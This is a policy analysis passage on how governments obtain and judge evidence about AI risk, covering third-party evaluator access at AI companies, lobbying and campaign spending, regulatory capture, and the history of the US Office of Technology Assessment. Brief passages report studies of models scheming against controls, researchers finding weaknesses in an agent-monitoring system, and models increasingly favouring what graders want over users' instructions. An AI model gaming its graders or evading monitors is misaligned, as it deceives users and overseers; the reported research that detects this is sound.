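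OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access", but critics think the company has fallen well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' scopes were very narrow. Only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

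The assessors' own announcements largely support the critics. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* rejects the description "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce controls its report, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a serious gap for governments because dangerous abilities may appear first in internal models.

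Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are there to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they can publish a problem that an employee tells them about only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what its staff can reveal. Apollo can partly offset this by telling readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

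METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

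When evaluators get better access to a company, the public does not always get better evidence. Two METR reviews of Anthropic from autumn 2026 illustrate this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal risk report. It was done under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the evaluators saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms much of what was missing.

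A minister who reads the second review therefore learns what METR believes but cannot check most of the reasons. That may be enough when evaluators use settled methods, as financial auditors do. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that evaluators of loss-of-control risk have such methods. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers need to see the evidence to develop safety standards, and that the science is not yet mature enough to justify talk of "auditing". METR's experience supports this. It reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain. More readers could help to find mistakes when the people with full access are unsure.

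Even so, outsiders with access have found problems that companies missed. In October 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that two researchers, one of them from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. A government that waited for perfect terms of access would have gone without these findings. But this access depends on voluntary contracts rather than statutory powers, so a government cannot count on such findings when it most needs them.

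### When secrecy helps, and when openness does

Some of what companies withhold should stay private. Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It said it redacted parts of the October assessment to avoid speeding up other AI developers. A government worried about the pace of AI might well share that aim. However, a company that only wanted to protect its lead over competitors could give the same explanation, and readers who cannot see the redacted passages cannot tell the two motives apart.

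Sharing secrets with evaluators also creates a security risk. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other, attackers searched METR's systems for weak points. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that held the secrets of several AI companies would be an attractive target, and a small nonprofit may find it harder to defend itself than a large company would.

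Companies also publish much of the evidence that governments already use. Bengio and colleagues record that twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of frontier AI in 2025. Companies' security teams also provide some of the evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Some of the evidence companies help to publish is unflattering. For example, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research on a study which found that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what their graders wanted over users' instructions. A company that cared only about looking safe would have had little reason to take part. But most of this evidence is published voluntarily, so a company can stop publishing just when the results become most worrying.

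Open-weight models reduce governments' dependence on developers. Their developers publish the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. METR assessed several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without either company's involvement, but it lists its assessments of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models as partnerships. A government laboratory could test an open-weight model for as long as it liked and publish the results without asking permission.

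Releasing a model's weights also lets malicious users run it, and the developer cannot recall the model if tests go badly. Governments can learn little from the weights about how the developer trained the model, what went wrong during training, or what more powerful systems the developer is using internally. For that, they still need information from inside the company.

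## Does firms' economic weight change how governments judge risk?

A government that knew everything a company knew could still go easy on it, because it also wants the company's investment. Economic weight can affect official judgement in three ways:

- Direct influence: a company lobbies officials, pays for election campaigns, or hires people who used to work in government.
- Structural power: officials protect a company's interests because the country depends on its investment, jobs or products, even if the company never lobbies.
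- Influence over the questions: a company affects which risks officials study and which policies they consider, often before anyone drafts a law.

Each needs a different remedy. For example, a public register of lobbyists' meetings does not address structural power, which can affect decisions without any meeting.

### What counts as capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when public policy comes to serve an industry's interest rather than the public's. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. For example, an established haulage firm gains if the government stops issuing licences to new ones.

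Later researchers widened the idea of capture to include rules that are too weak. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) says that capture occurs when industry influence produces a policy that harms the public interest. By this definition, it is not capture if a company persuades a minister to drop a useless rule, or if ministers devise a bad policy without industry influence. The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts interviewed for the study named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

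AI companies face both versions of the charge. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the California safety law the company had supported exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This answers Stigler's version of the charge fairly well, because the law puts its main burden on the leading companies. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried instead that industry would secure weak rules or none.

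Other industries may also try to influence AI policy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, health workers and other established professionals. A central AI regulator would probably hear from them, and they would have a reason to exaggerate AI's dangers.

### Lobbying and job moves

Washington lobbyists received a record of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In early 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026).

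Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). These totals do not show what the companies asked for. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic's subjects included AI safety standards and export controls. A company can lobby on either subject to make the rules stricter or looser.

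Technology companies spend €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, a third more than in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. The figure comes from an analysis of the EU's lobbying register by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

In October 2025 the European Commission said it was not considering a pause in the AI Act, Euronews (2025) reported. Three weeks later it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that would delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, by up to 16 months. Two campaign groups compared eight major changes in the package with technology companies' requests and found that seven matched closely, according to The Good Lobby (2026).

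A match does not prove that lobbying caused the change. The Commission said the reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. Google, Microsoft and Meta met more often with far-right groups in the European Parliament before the proposal, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*. But those groups had expressed support for deregulation, so the companies may have been meeting allies rather than changing anyone's mind.

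A more serious complaint from The Good Lobby is that the Commission skipped public consultations and the impact assessments in which officials estimate what a change in the law would do. Without an assessment, companies do not need to distort the government's estimate of the risk, because the government has not made one.

Job moves between government and AI companies are harder to count, and experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues disagreed about how much they matter. They cited Cédric O, a former senior French official who helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted it. An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody has offered a job. But companies also hire people who understand strict rules, so being strict need not ruin an official's chances of being hired. Banning such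 moves would make it harder for governments to recruit technical staff, who are already scarce.

### The 2026 midterm elections

The US elections of November 2026 were the first large test of AI campaign money. Most of it went through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two main networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

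Leading the Future started with about $100 million but did badly. It lost the only competitive general-election race it entered, for a South Carolina Senate seat, even though linked groups had spent $4.8 million there. Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that groups favouring AI safety "won big". One of them, Tomorrow Together, won all six of its races (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*). Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less and thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely.

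The result is good evidence that a rich industry cannot simply buy the Congress it wants, but weaker evidence that money doesn't matter, because the winning side spent more. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs that favoured safety or opposed the industry spent $44.4 million, against $27.9 million on the other side. The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York, where Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost, though the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

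AI probably decided few of these races. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a pre-election poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. A record of six wins out of six also means little unless the races were close. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the cryptocurrency industry's main network won all 74 races in which it backed a favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

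Anthropic's money supported one side and money from OpenAI's president supported the other, so this was not simply a contest between industry and the public. Whichever side won, some people in the AI industry would have got the result they had funded.

### Power without lobbying

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a "privileged position" in politics. In a market economy, companies decide whether to invest and hire, and voters punish governments when companies don't, so officials look after business without being asked.

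Suppose a safety rule would prevent expected harm worth 10 and cost companies 4. Suppose also that officials think there is a 20% chance that a company will respond by moving an investment worth 40 abroad.

cost to the government = 4 + (20% × 40) = 12

The government rejects the rule, although no company has threatened to leave. The rule would still have been worth having for the world as a whole, because the investment would have moved abroad rather than disappeared. If the other country adopted the same rule, the company would have no reason to move, and the cost would fall back to 4.

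The officials in this example estimated the harm correctly. Structural power changed their decision but not their assessment of the risk. It may affect their assessments later if they stop commissioning studies of rules they expect ministers to reject.

Governments are open about how much they want from AI. The UK government's AI action plan, published in January 2025, came with an estimate that AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year to the economy, and an announcement that three companies would invest £14 billion and create 13,250 jobs. The same month, President Trump signed an executive order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* calls AI the driving force behind the US economy.

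Investors can put pressure on a government before it has proposed anything. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) report in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that technology shares fell sharply after the midterms on fears that the Democrats' victory would slow the building of data centres. Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity. Falling share prices can influence legislators who worry about voters' pensions, even without lobbying.

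### Rivalry between states

Competition with another country strengthens structural power, because the government fears losing military and political advantage as well as jobs. In the example above, officials who valued the investment at 100 instead of 40 would put the cost of the rule at 24 and reject it even if it prevented twice as much harm.

Rivalry with another country can make a government less cautious than the companies developing a technology. In September 2026 the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. According to *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), President Trump replied that there was a "conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China, and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Lobbying by those companies does not explain his refusal well, because their leaders had just publicly asked for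 these measures. Some of them may have wanted something different in private, but the president's stated reason was the race with China.

An agreement between the rivals would remove much of this pressure if each could check that the other was complying. Without one, a government may prefer not to examine a risk closely, because a finding that its own companies are moving too fast would be awkward to publish and useful to its rival.

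### When users take the company's side

Lindblom wrote about companies that provide jobs. The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020) that companies such as Amazon, Google and Uber have another source of power. Millions of people use their services every day and may oppose a government that threatens to make those services worse or more expensive.

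In 2015, for example, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit the number of Uber cars. Uber changed its app to show customers how long they might have to wait under the plan, and the city shelved it. But Uber's power did not last, and New York passed a limit in 2018, when concern about traffic and drivers' pay had grown.

AI companies have many users but much less public goodwill. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that 26% of US voters have positive feelings about AI and 46% have negative ones. People who rely on a chatbot may still support rules for the company that makes it, especially if they expect the rules to change the chatbot very little.

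Lindblom's mechanism is also weaker when voters don't want the investment. Stan reports that US voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. A mayor gains little from attracting an investment that residents have voted to keep out. National leaders may still want it, because they get the growth and the strategic advantage while particular towns bear the noise and higher electricity bills.

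### Who chooses the questions?

Wei and colleagues studied which kinds of influence matter most in US policy on general-purpose AI. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They asked which outcomes would count as capture, showed the experts a list of ways companies might influence policy, and asked which were most relevant. The table shows the channels experts identified most often.

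| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and policies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying through meetings, events and similar contact | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Sharing some facts and withholding others | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
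| Media capture | Influencing journalists and news coverage | 7 |

Agenda-setting came first, ahead of ordinary lobbying. For example, if officials spend a year discussing how hospitals and banks should use AI safely, they may never ask whether the developer should have released the model, even if no one gives them false information.

The counts reflect what these experts noticed, not how much each channel changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and nobody in it worked for a general-purpose AI developer at the time. Showing the experts a list may also have prompted them to mention things they would not have raised themselves. Experts in only four interviews thought donations and gifts were already important, but Leading the Future launched 18 months later. Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, although many worried about the industry's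 influence.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues identify 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, most often attempts to influence how people think and talk about AI or to get around the law. The usual justifications include appeals to the national interest and the claim that regulation stifles innovation. The list is useful evidence of how companies and governments argue, but an attempt at influence is capture only if it succeeds and harms the public.

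Companies also affect the questions governments ask about risk, through the researchers whom officials consult. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for large technology companies or received money from them. Governments therefore have few technical advisers with no connection to the industry, though such connections do not make the researchers' findings wrong.

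Critics make a similar charge against philanthropists who worry about AI. In 2023 the news site Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies through a fellowship programme run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said that the programme drew attention from present harms to speculative catastrophes, and that strict licensing would benefit leading AI companies with links to the same network.

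Supporters reply that the host offices choose the fellows and direct their work, and that Congress badly needs people who understand the technology. They can also point out that technology companies have helped pay for similar fellowships. The host offices' control answers the suggestion that a donor gives the fellows orders, but it does not fully address the concern about agenda-setting, because a fellow who sincerely believes one risk matters most will tend to raise it without instructions.

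Philanthropists usually have less to gain financially from a rule than companies do, but they can be just as mistaken about which risks matter. The most practical way for governments to counter both kinds of influence is to pay for their own technical staff.

### Has influence reached risk assessment itself?

Most of this evidence concerns laws. A government can pass a weak law after an honest assessment, so influence over assessment needs separate evidence.

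*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, a tactic known as information capture. It examines 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from US agencies.

In comments of the same length, universities, advocacy groups, public bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies. Companies were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work, but 64% of their own research that they cited had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

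This makes one form of influence look unlikely but leaves others open. The study does not cover private meetings, and it counts citations rather than measuring their effect on officials. Officials may give more weight to a company's unsupported statement about its own model than to ten academic papers, because nobody else has tested the model. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the people who have it, and those people often work for the dominant companies.

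Another test is how governments have changed the public bodies that assess AI. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, crime and help with making chemical or biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change and that the new focus would help "unleash AI and grow the economy". The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services, so the government was seeking help from a company whose models its institute tested.

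In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It would also assess foreign AI systems and help American companies resist "burdensome" regulation abroad.

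Both governments gave economic reasons, as Lindblom would have predicted, but neither case shows that companies asked for the change. Trump's election is a simpler explanation for the American change, and the British government may have wanted to stay close to Washington. There was also a reasonable argument for concentrating on weapons and cyberattacks, where a failure could kill many people. The British change mainly removed bias, a present harm, from the institute's focus. Long-horizon risks stayed on the agenda, and in July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

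The American change is more worrying because it asks one body both to test an industry's products and to promote the industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission likewise both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress voted in 1974 to split it up, after critics had complained for years that promotion was weakening its attention to safety.

Even so, the US government continues to assess AI risk. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force first met in October 2026, a month after Trump's remark about a conspiracy. It commissioned a report on the dangers of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The government was therefore still examining loss of control despite economic and strategic pressure, though that pressure could still affect who assesses the risks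 and what the government publishes.

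## What does a technology assessment office do, and does it work?

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, done to inform public decisions. A legislature can set up its own office for this work so that it does not have to depend on ministers or companies for its facts. The best-known such office is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which the US Congress created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995.

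In the 1960s members of Congress had to vote on expensive scientific programmes with little technical help. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often took expert advice from the same scientists who had thought of a programme and would spend the money. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) traces the idea of technology assessment to concern about environmental damage, but finds that Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) mainly because it wanted advice independent of the executive branch. In *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), the Congressional Research Service counts about 750 OTA reports, papers and other documents. In its last decade OTA had at most 143 permanent staff, and its budget peaked in 1992 at $35.1 million in 2019 prices.

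### From request to report

OTA's main product was the full assessment, which took one to two years. The office described the process in *The Assessment Process*:

1. A committee chair asked for a study, often together with the committee's senior member from the other party. OTA's board and its director could also propose one.
2. The board decided whether to go ahead. It consisted of six senators and six representatives, half from each party.
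3. OTA assembled an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the subject. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. Its members did not have to agree, and OTA looked for people who would not.
4. A small staff team did the research and writing, with help from contractors and workshops.
5. Outside experts reviewed the draft. The team decided which criticisms to accept.
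6. The director and then the board approved the report for release. It set out policy options but did not recommend one.

*Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical study for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that an assessment cost about $500,000 on average and could have as many as 100 outside reviewers. The director and the board received a memo listing the reviewers' main criticisms and OTA's replies. Warner also reports that board meetings lasted less than an hour on average, because legislators' aides had usually settled any disagreement beforehand. OTA staff also suggested subjects to committees, which then "requested" them. Warner's source, a Senate aide, called this lobbying, but without such suggestions, a long-horizon risk that no legislator has heard of would never prompt a request.

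Because the reports made no recommendations, both parties could use the same report, and choices about values were left to elected legislators. But a busy legislator could read a list of options and still not know which one the evidence favoured.

### The missile defence dispute

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". OTA expected Congress to ask about this and hired Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, to write a background paper on directed-energy weapons such as lasers. A background paper was quicker than an assessment because it skipped several steps. This one had no advisory panel, and the board did not review it. According to Warner, the contract cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without the board's approval. Before Carter had finished, a Republican and a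 Democratic senator asked OTA to publish the paper in time for a hearing.

In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984), Carter assessed weapons that nobody had built by relying on physics that was unlikely to change and asking how the Soviet Union could respond to each weapon. For example, a laser in space would have to hit a missile while its engines were still burning. The engines burned for about three minutes on the newest American missile and five on the largest Soviet ones. But studies for the Pentagon had found that engineers could build a missile that burned for less than a minute if they cut its payload by 25%. Its engines would also stop inside the atmosphere, where some beams cannot reach. A defence that took decades to develop might therefore face missiles designed to defeat it.

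Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote" that neither public expectations nor national policy should rest on it. He left open whether a partial defence was worth having.

The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Critics also said it revealed secrets. OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked three outside experts to read the paper and the Pentagon's objections. They backed the paper, and OTA did not withdraw it. Warner complained that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. One of them, William Perry, later chaired OTA's advisory council, according to an OTA annual report. The review would have been more convincing if both sides had chosen the reviewers.

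By then Gibbons had tightened the rules. In a May 1984 memo, *TAB Review of OTA Documents*, he told the board that an advisory panel and the board had to review papers on sufficiently controversial subjects before release. This made such papers harder to attack, but it also gave legislators a chance to delay findings they disliked.

The board had ordered a full assessment of missile defence a month before Carter's paper came out, and that study did go through the usual steps. Two committees requested it, and its 21-member panel included Carter, executives from companies that built missiles and spacecraft, and Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had signed a letter criticising Carter's paper. Warner thought opponents of missile defence still outnumbered supporters by about four to one.

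The resulting report, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), was meant to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate. It set out both sides' arguments and described alternative research programmes without choosing between them. On the central technical question, however, its conclusion matched Carter's. Protecting the US population appeared impossible if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it, but protecting a substantial share of American missiles looked feasible.

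Les Aspin, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, used the report to criticise the programme. A Pentagon spokesman rejected Aspin's conclusion but admitted that he had not seen the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on 'Star Wars'*. OTA's later report, *SDI* (1988), examined the software the system would need and concluded that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time the United States used it against a Soviet attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*.

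A legislature's technology assessment office can contradict the executive, even about a president's favourite programme. The US Office of Technology Assessment did so three times in four years, with access to classified information, and Congress kept funding it for several more years.

### Why Congress closed OTA

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to make government smaller, starting with Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $21 million a year. Its critics said it was slow, biased and duplicated other agencies' work.

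Critics were partly right that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said that too many reports arrived after Congress had decided. OTA's supporters replied that its staff also gave briefings, testimony and short papers before a study was finished. Carter's paper shows that OTA could work fast and what it gave up to do so.

Frank Press, the head of the National Academy of Sciences, made the opposite complaint in 1984. He said that OTA had become so popular with Congress that it had too little time for the distant future (Burnham 1984, *Little-Known Agency Draws Worldwide Interest*). A delay of 18 months may not matter much for a harm that is 50 years away and develops slowly, but it matters more for AI, which can change a great deal in 18 months.

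Representative Ron Packard, whose subcommittee handled the budget, argued that OTA duplicated work that the Congressional Research Service and Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), could do. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants rather than scientists, and that the research service was busy answering members' questions. Later events support Inouye. The Congressional Research Service lists only 16 technology assessments by GAO from 2002 to April 2020, while Warner put OTA's output at 15 to 20 full reports a year. No other agency was producing that many, although this does not prove that Congress needed them all.

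Whether OTA was biased is harder to judge. A 1980 book claimed that its reports matched the views of Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat on its board, and Senator Jesse Helms called its missile work "pernicious and distorted". Yet Warner, one of OTA's sharpest critics, thought its quality control was as careful as that of similar agencies, and Charles Grassley, a Republican senator on the board, defended its analyses as credible.

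Even with an evenly divided board, one party could have more influence over which questions OTA studied. Committee chairs belong to the majority party, and Democrats controlled the House from the time OTA began work until 1995. An office can seem partisan if one party asks most of the questions, even if it answers them all honestly. OTA reduced this problem by seeking support from both parties for each study.

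The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA stayed neutral because neutrality was its best way to survive. An adviser who serves only the president can do well by supporting the president's policies. OTA served many committees and both parties, so taking sides would have alienated some of the people it depended on. But neutrality left it with few passionate defenders when the new majority wanted a visible cut to Congress's own budget.

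According to Duffany (2025) in *Bring back the OTA*, Granger Morgan, a former OTA staff member, thinks the missile studies also made enemies. That may be true, but OTA's budget did not peak until 1992, so the dispute cannot be the whole explanation. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA. It could revive the office by funding it and appointing a new board, but every attempt so far has failed. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to revive the office, but the final budget left the money out.

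### What Congress has now

GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019 and planned to expand it from 49 staff to as many as 140. By September 2025 the team had published close to 40 technology assessments, about six a year, according to Duffany. It also publishes two-page explainers, including one on AI agents, and has begun horizon scanning, the routine search for early signs of new risks and opportunities. The explainers partly address the old complaint about slowness. But the team has no equivalent of OTA's board, so fewer legislators have a personal stake in its work.

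In 2025 a House spending bill would have cut GAO's budget by 49%. The head of GAO, Gene Dodaro, warned that the agency would have to cut its staff by 63%, stop all technical assistance to Congress and reduce its spending on science and technology. Congress instead kept GAO's budget at about $812 million, the same as the year before, in the spending law of November 2025. The dispute was mostly about GAO's other work, but it came close to seriously damaging the technology team.

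In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, published two draft bills, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* and the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*.

| | Tech FUTURES | Tech CONNECT |
|---|---|---|
| What it would create | No new body, but a basis in law for GAO's existing team | A new Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor |
| Who would lead it | A director appointed by the head of GAO after consulting committees | An adviser appointed by the leaders of the two houses for a renewable five-year term |
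| Who could ask for work | Any committee or member of Congress; the director could also start some work | Any committee or member of Congress |
| Main tasks | Studies of technologies and policy alternatives, horizon scanning, briefings | Assessments, monthly briefings, help for committees hiring experts, a database of fellowships |
| Money | Up to $13.4 million a year | No amount stated |
| Duration | Congress would have to renew it after ten years | No end date |

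Under Tech CONNECT, the two leaders would choose the adviser from six candidates, three from the Congressional Research Service and three from GAO's technology team. The deputy would come from the other agency.

Tech FUTURES would do more for long-horizon risks because it would require horizon scanning and give staff "complete research independence". Its budget would be less than 40% of OTA's peak, even before adjusting for inflation since 2019, and Congress would still have to approve the funding each year.

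Tech CONNECT would give the adviser less protection than OTA's director had. Either house could dismiss the adviser by resolution, so a party that controlled one house could do it alone. Only OTA's board could remove its director, and neither party had a majority on the board. Technology industry leaders would contribute to the monthly briefings. They know a great deal, but this would also give companies a regular opportunity to influence which problems legislators discuss. Neither draft requires an advisory panel of people with opposing interests, which was one of OTA's best ideas.

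### Germany and Denmark

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had its own technology assessment office since 1990. It pays a research institute in Karlsruhe to run the office under a contract that it renews every few years. A small group of legislators, one from each party in parliament, prepares the choice of subjects and normally works by consensus. This gives every party a reason to take the reports seriously, but one party may be able to keep an awkward subject off the list.

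The German office has shown that parliamentary researchers can study an unlikely disaster before it happens. In 2011 it published a study of a long power cut across several German states. The office concluded that after only a few days the authorities would no longer be able to supply everyone with essential goods and services.

The Danish Board of Technology, which Denmark's parliament set up in the 1980s, became known for asking ordinary citizens. It held its first consensus conference in 1987, on genetic engineering. In the method it developed, the board chose a lay panel as follows:

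1. It invited people to apply, at first through newspaper advertisements and later by writing to about 2,000 randomly chosen adults.
2. Applicants sent a short letter about themselves and their reasons for wanting to take part.
3. The board picked about 15 people of different ages, occupations, education and regions. It left out specialists and anyone with a direct interest in the subject.

The panel was varied but not representative, because only people willing to give up several days applied. Its members spent two weekends learning about the subject and deciding what to ask. At a public conference of three or four days, they questioned experts and then wrote a report with their conclusions and recommendations. The experts could correct factual mistakes but could not change the panel's opinions.

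OTA's panels brought in organised groups and specialists, and OTA's staff wrote the report. Richard Sclove, an American advocate of the Danish approach, criticised OTA for having no good way to include the informed views of laypeople. One former staff member called the complaint that citizens had no part in its work "outrageous". Another admitted that OTA's efforts sometimes fell short, according to the Congressional Research Service.

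The Danish board used lay panels, but the government still ended its regular public funding after 2011. The board continued as an independent foundation.

### Use and accuracy

Most evidence about technology assessment offices concerns whether legislators used and trusted their reports. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993) is one of the more candid examples. Five of the office's staff reviewed 18 of its reports and asked current and former congressional staff for their views. These readers generally thought OTA was objective, with some lapses, but were less satisfied with its timing and writing. Former congressional staff found serious problems with the organisation of a third of the 12 reports they read. Many current staff had time to read only the summaries, and nearly half of the 18 reports had no index.

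The praise is encouraging, but OTA asked people who already used its work. The former staff agreed most strongly that a report should be readable, objective and timely. A report could be all three and still be wrong about the next 30 years, and the review did not check old predictions against what happened.

In 1989 a Danish lay panel opposed the general use of irradiation to preserve food, and parliament then allowed it only for dried spices. The panel succeeded if the aim was to influence legislation, but Hansen and Tickner judged food irradiation to be one of four genuine false alarms. The panel may still have represented the public well, since people can reasonably reject a safe process that they see no need for. Lay panels are better suited to finding out which risks citizens will accept than to estimating how large those risks are.

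OTA's missile studies had the opposite result. More than 40 years after Carter's paper, no country has a defence that could stop a large nuclear attack, as he and OTA expected. This doesn't fully test their prediction, because the United States never built the full system and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Congress kept funding the research throughout the 1980s, though usually with less than Reagan requested. OTA may have contributed to those reductions, but so did the programme's cost and opposition from Democrats.

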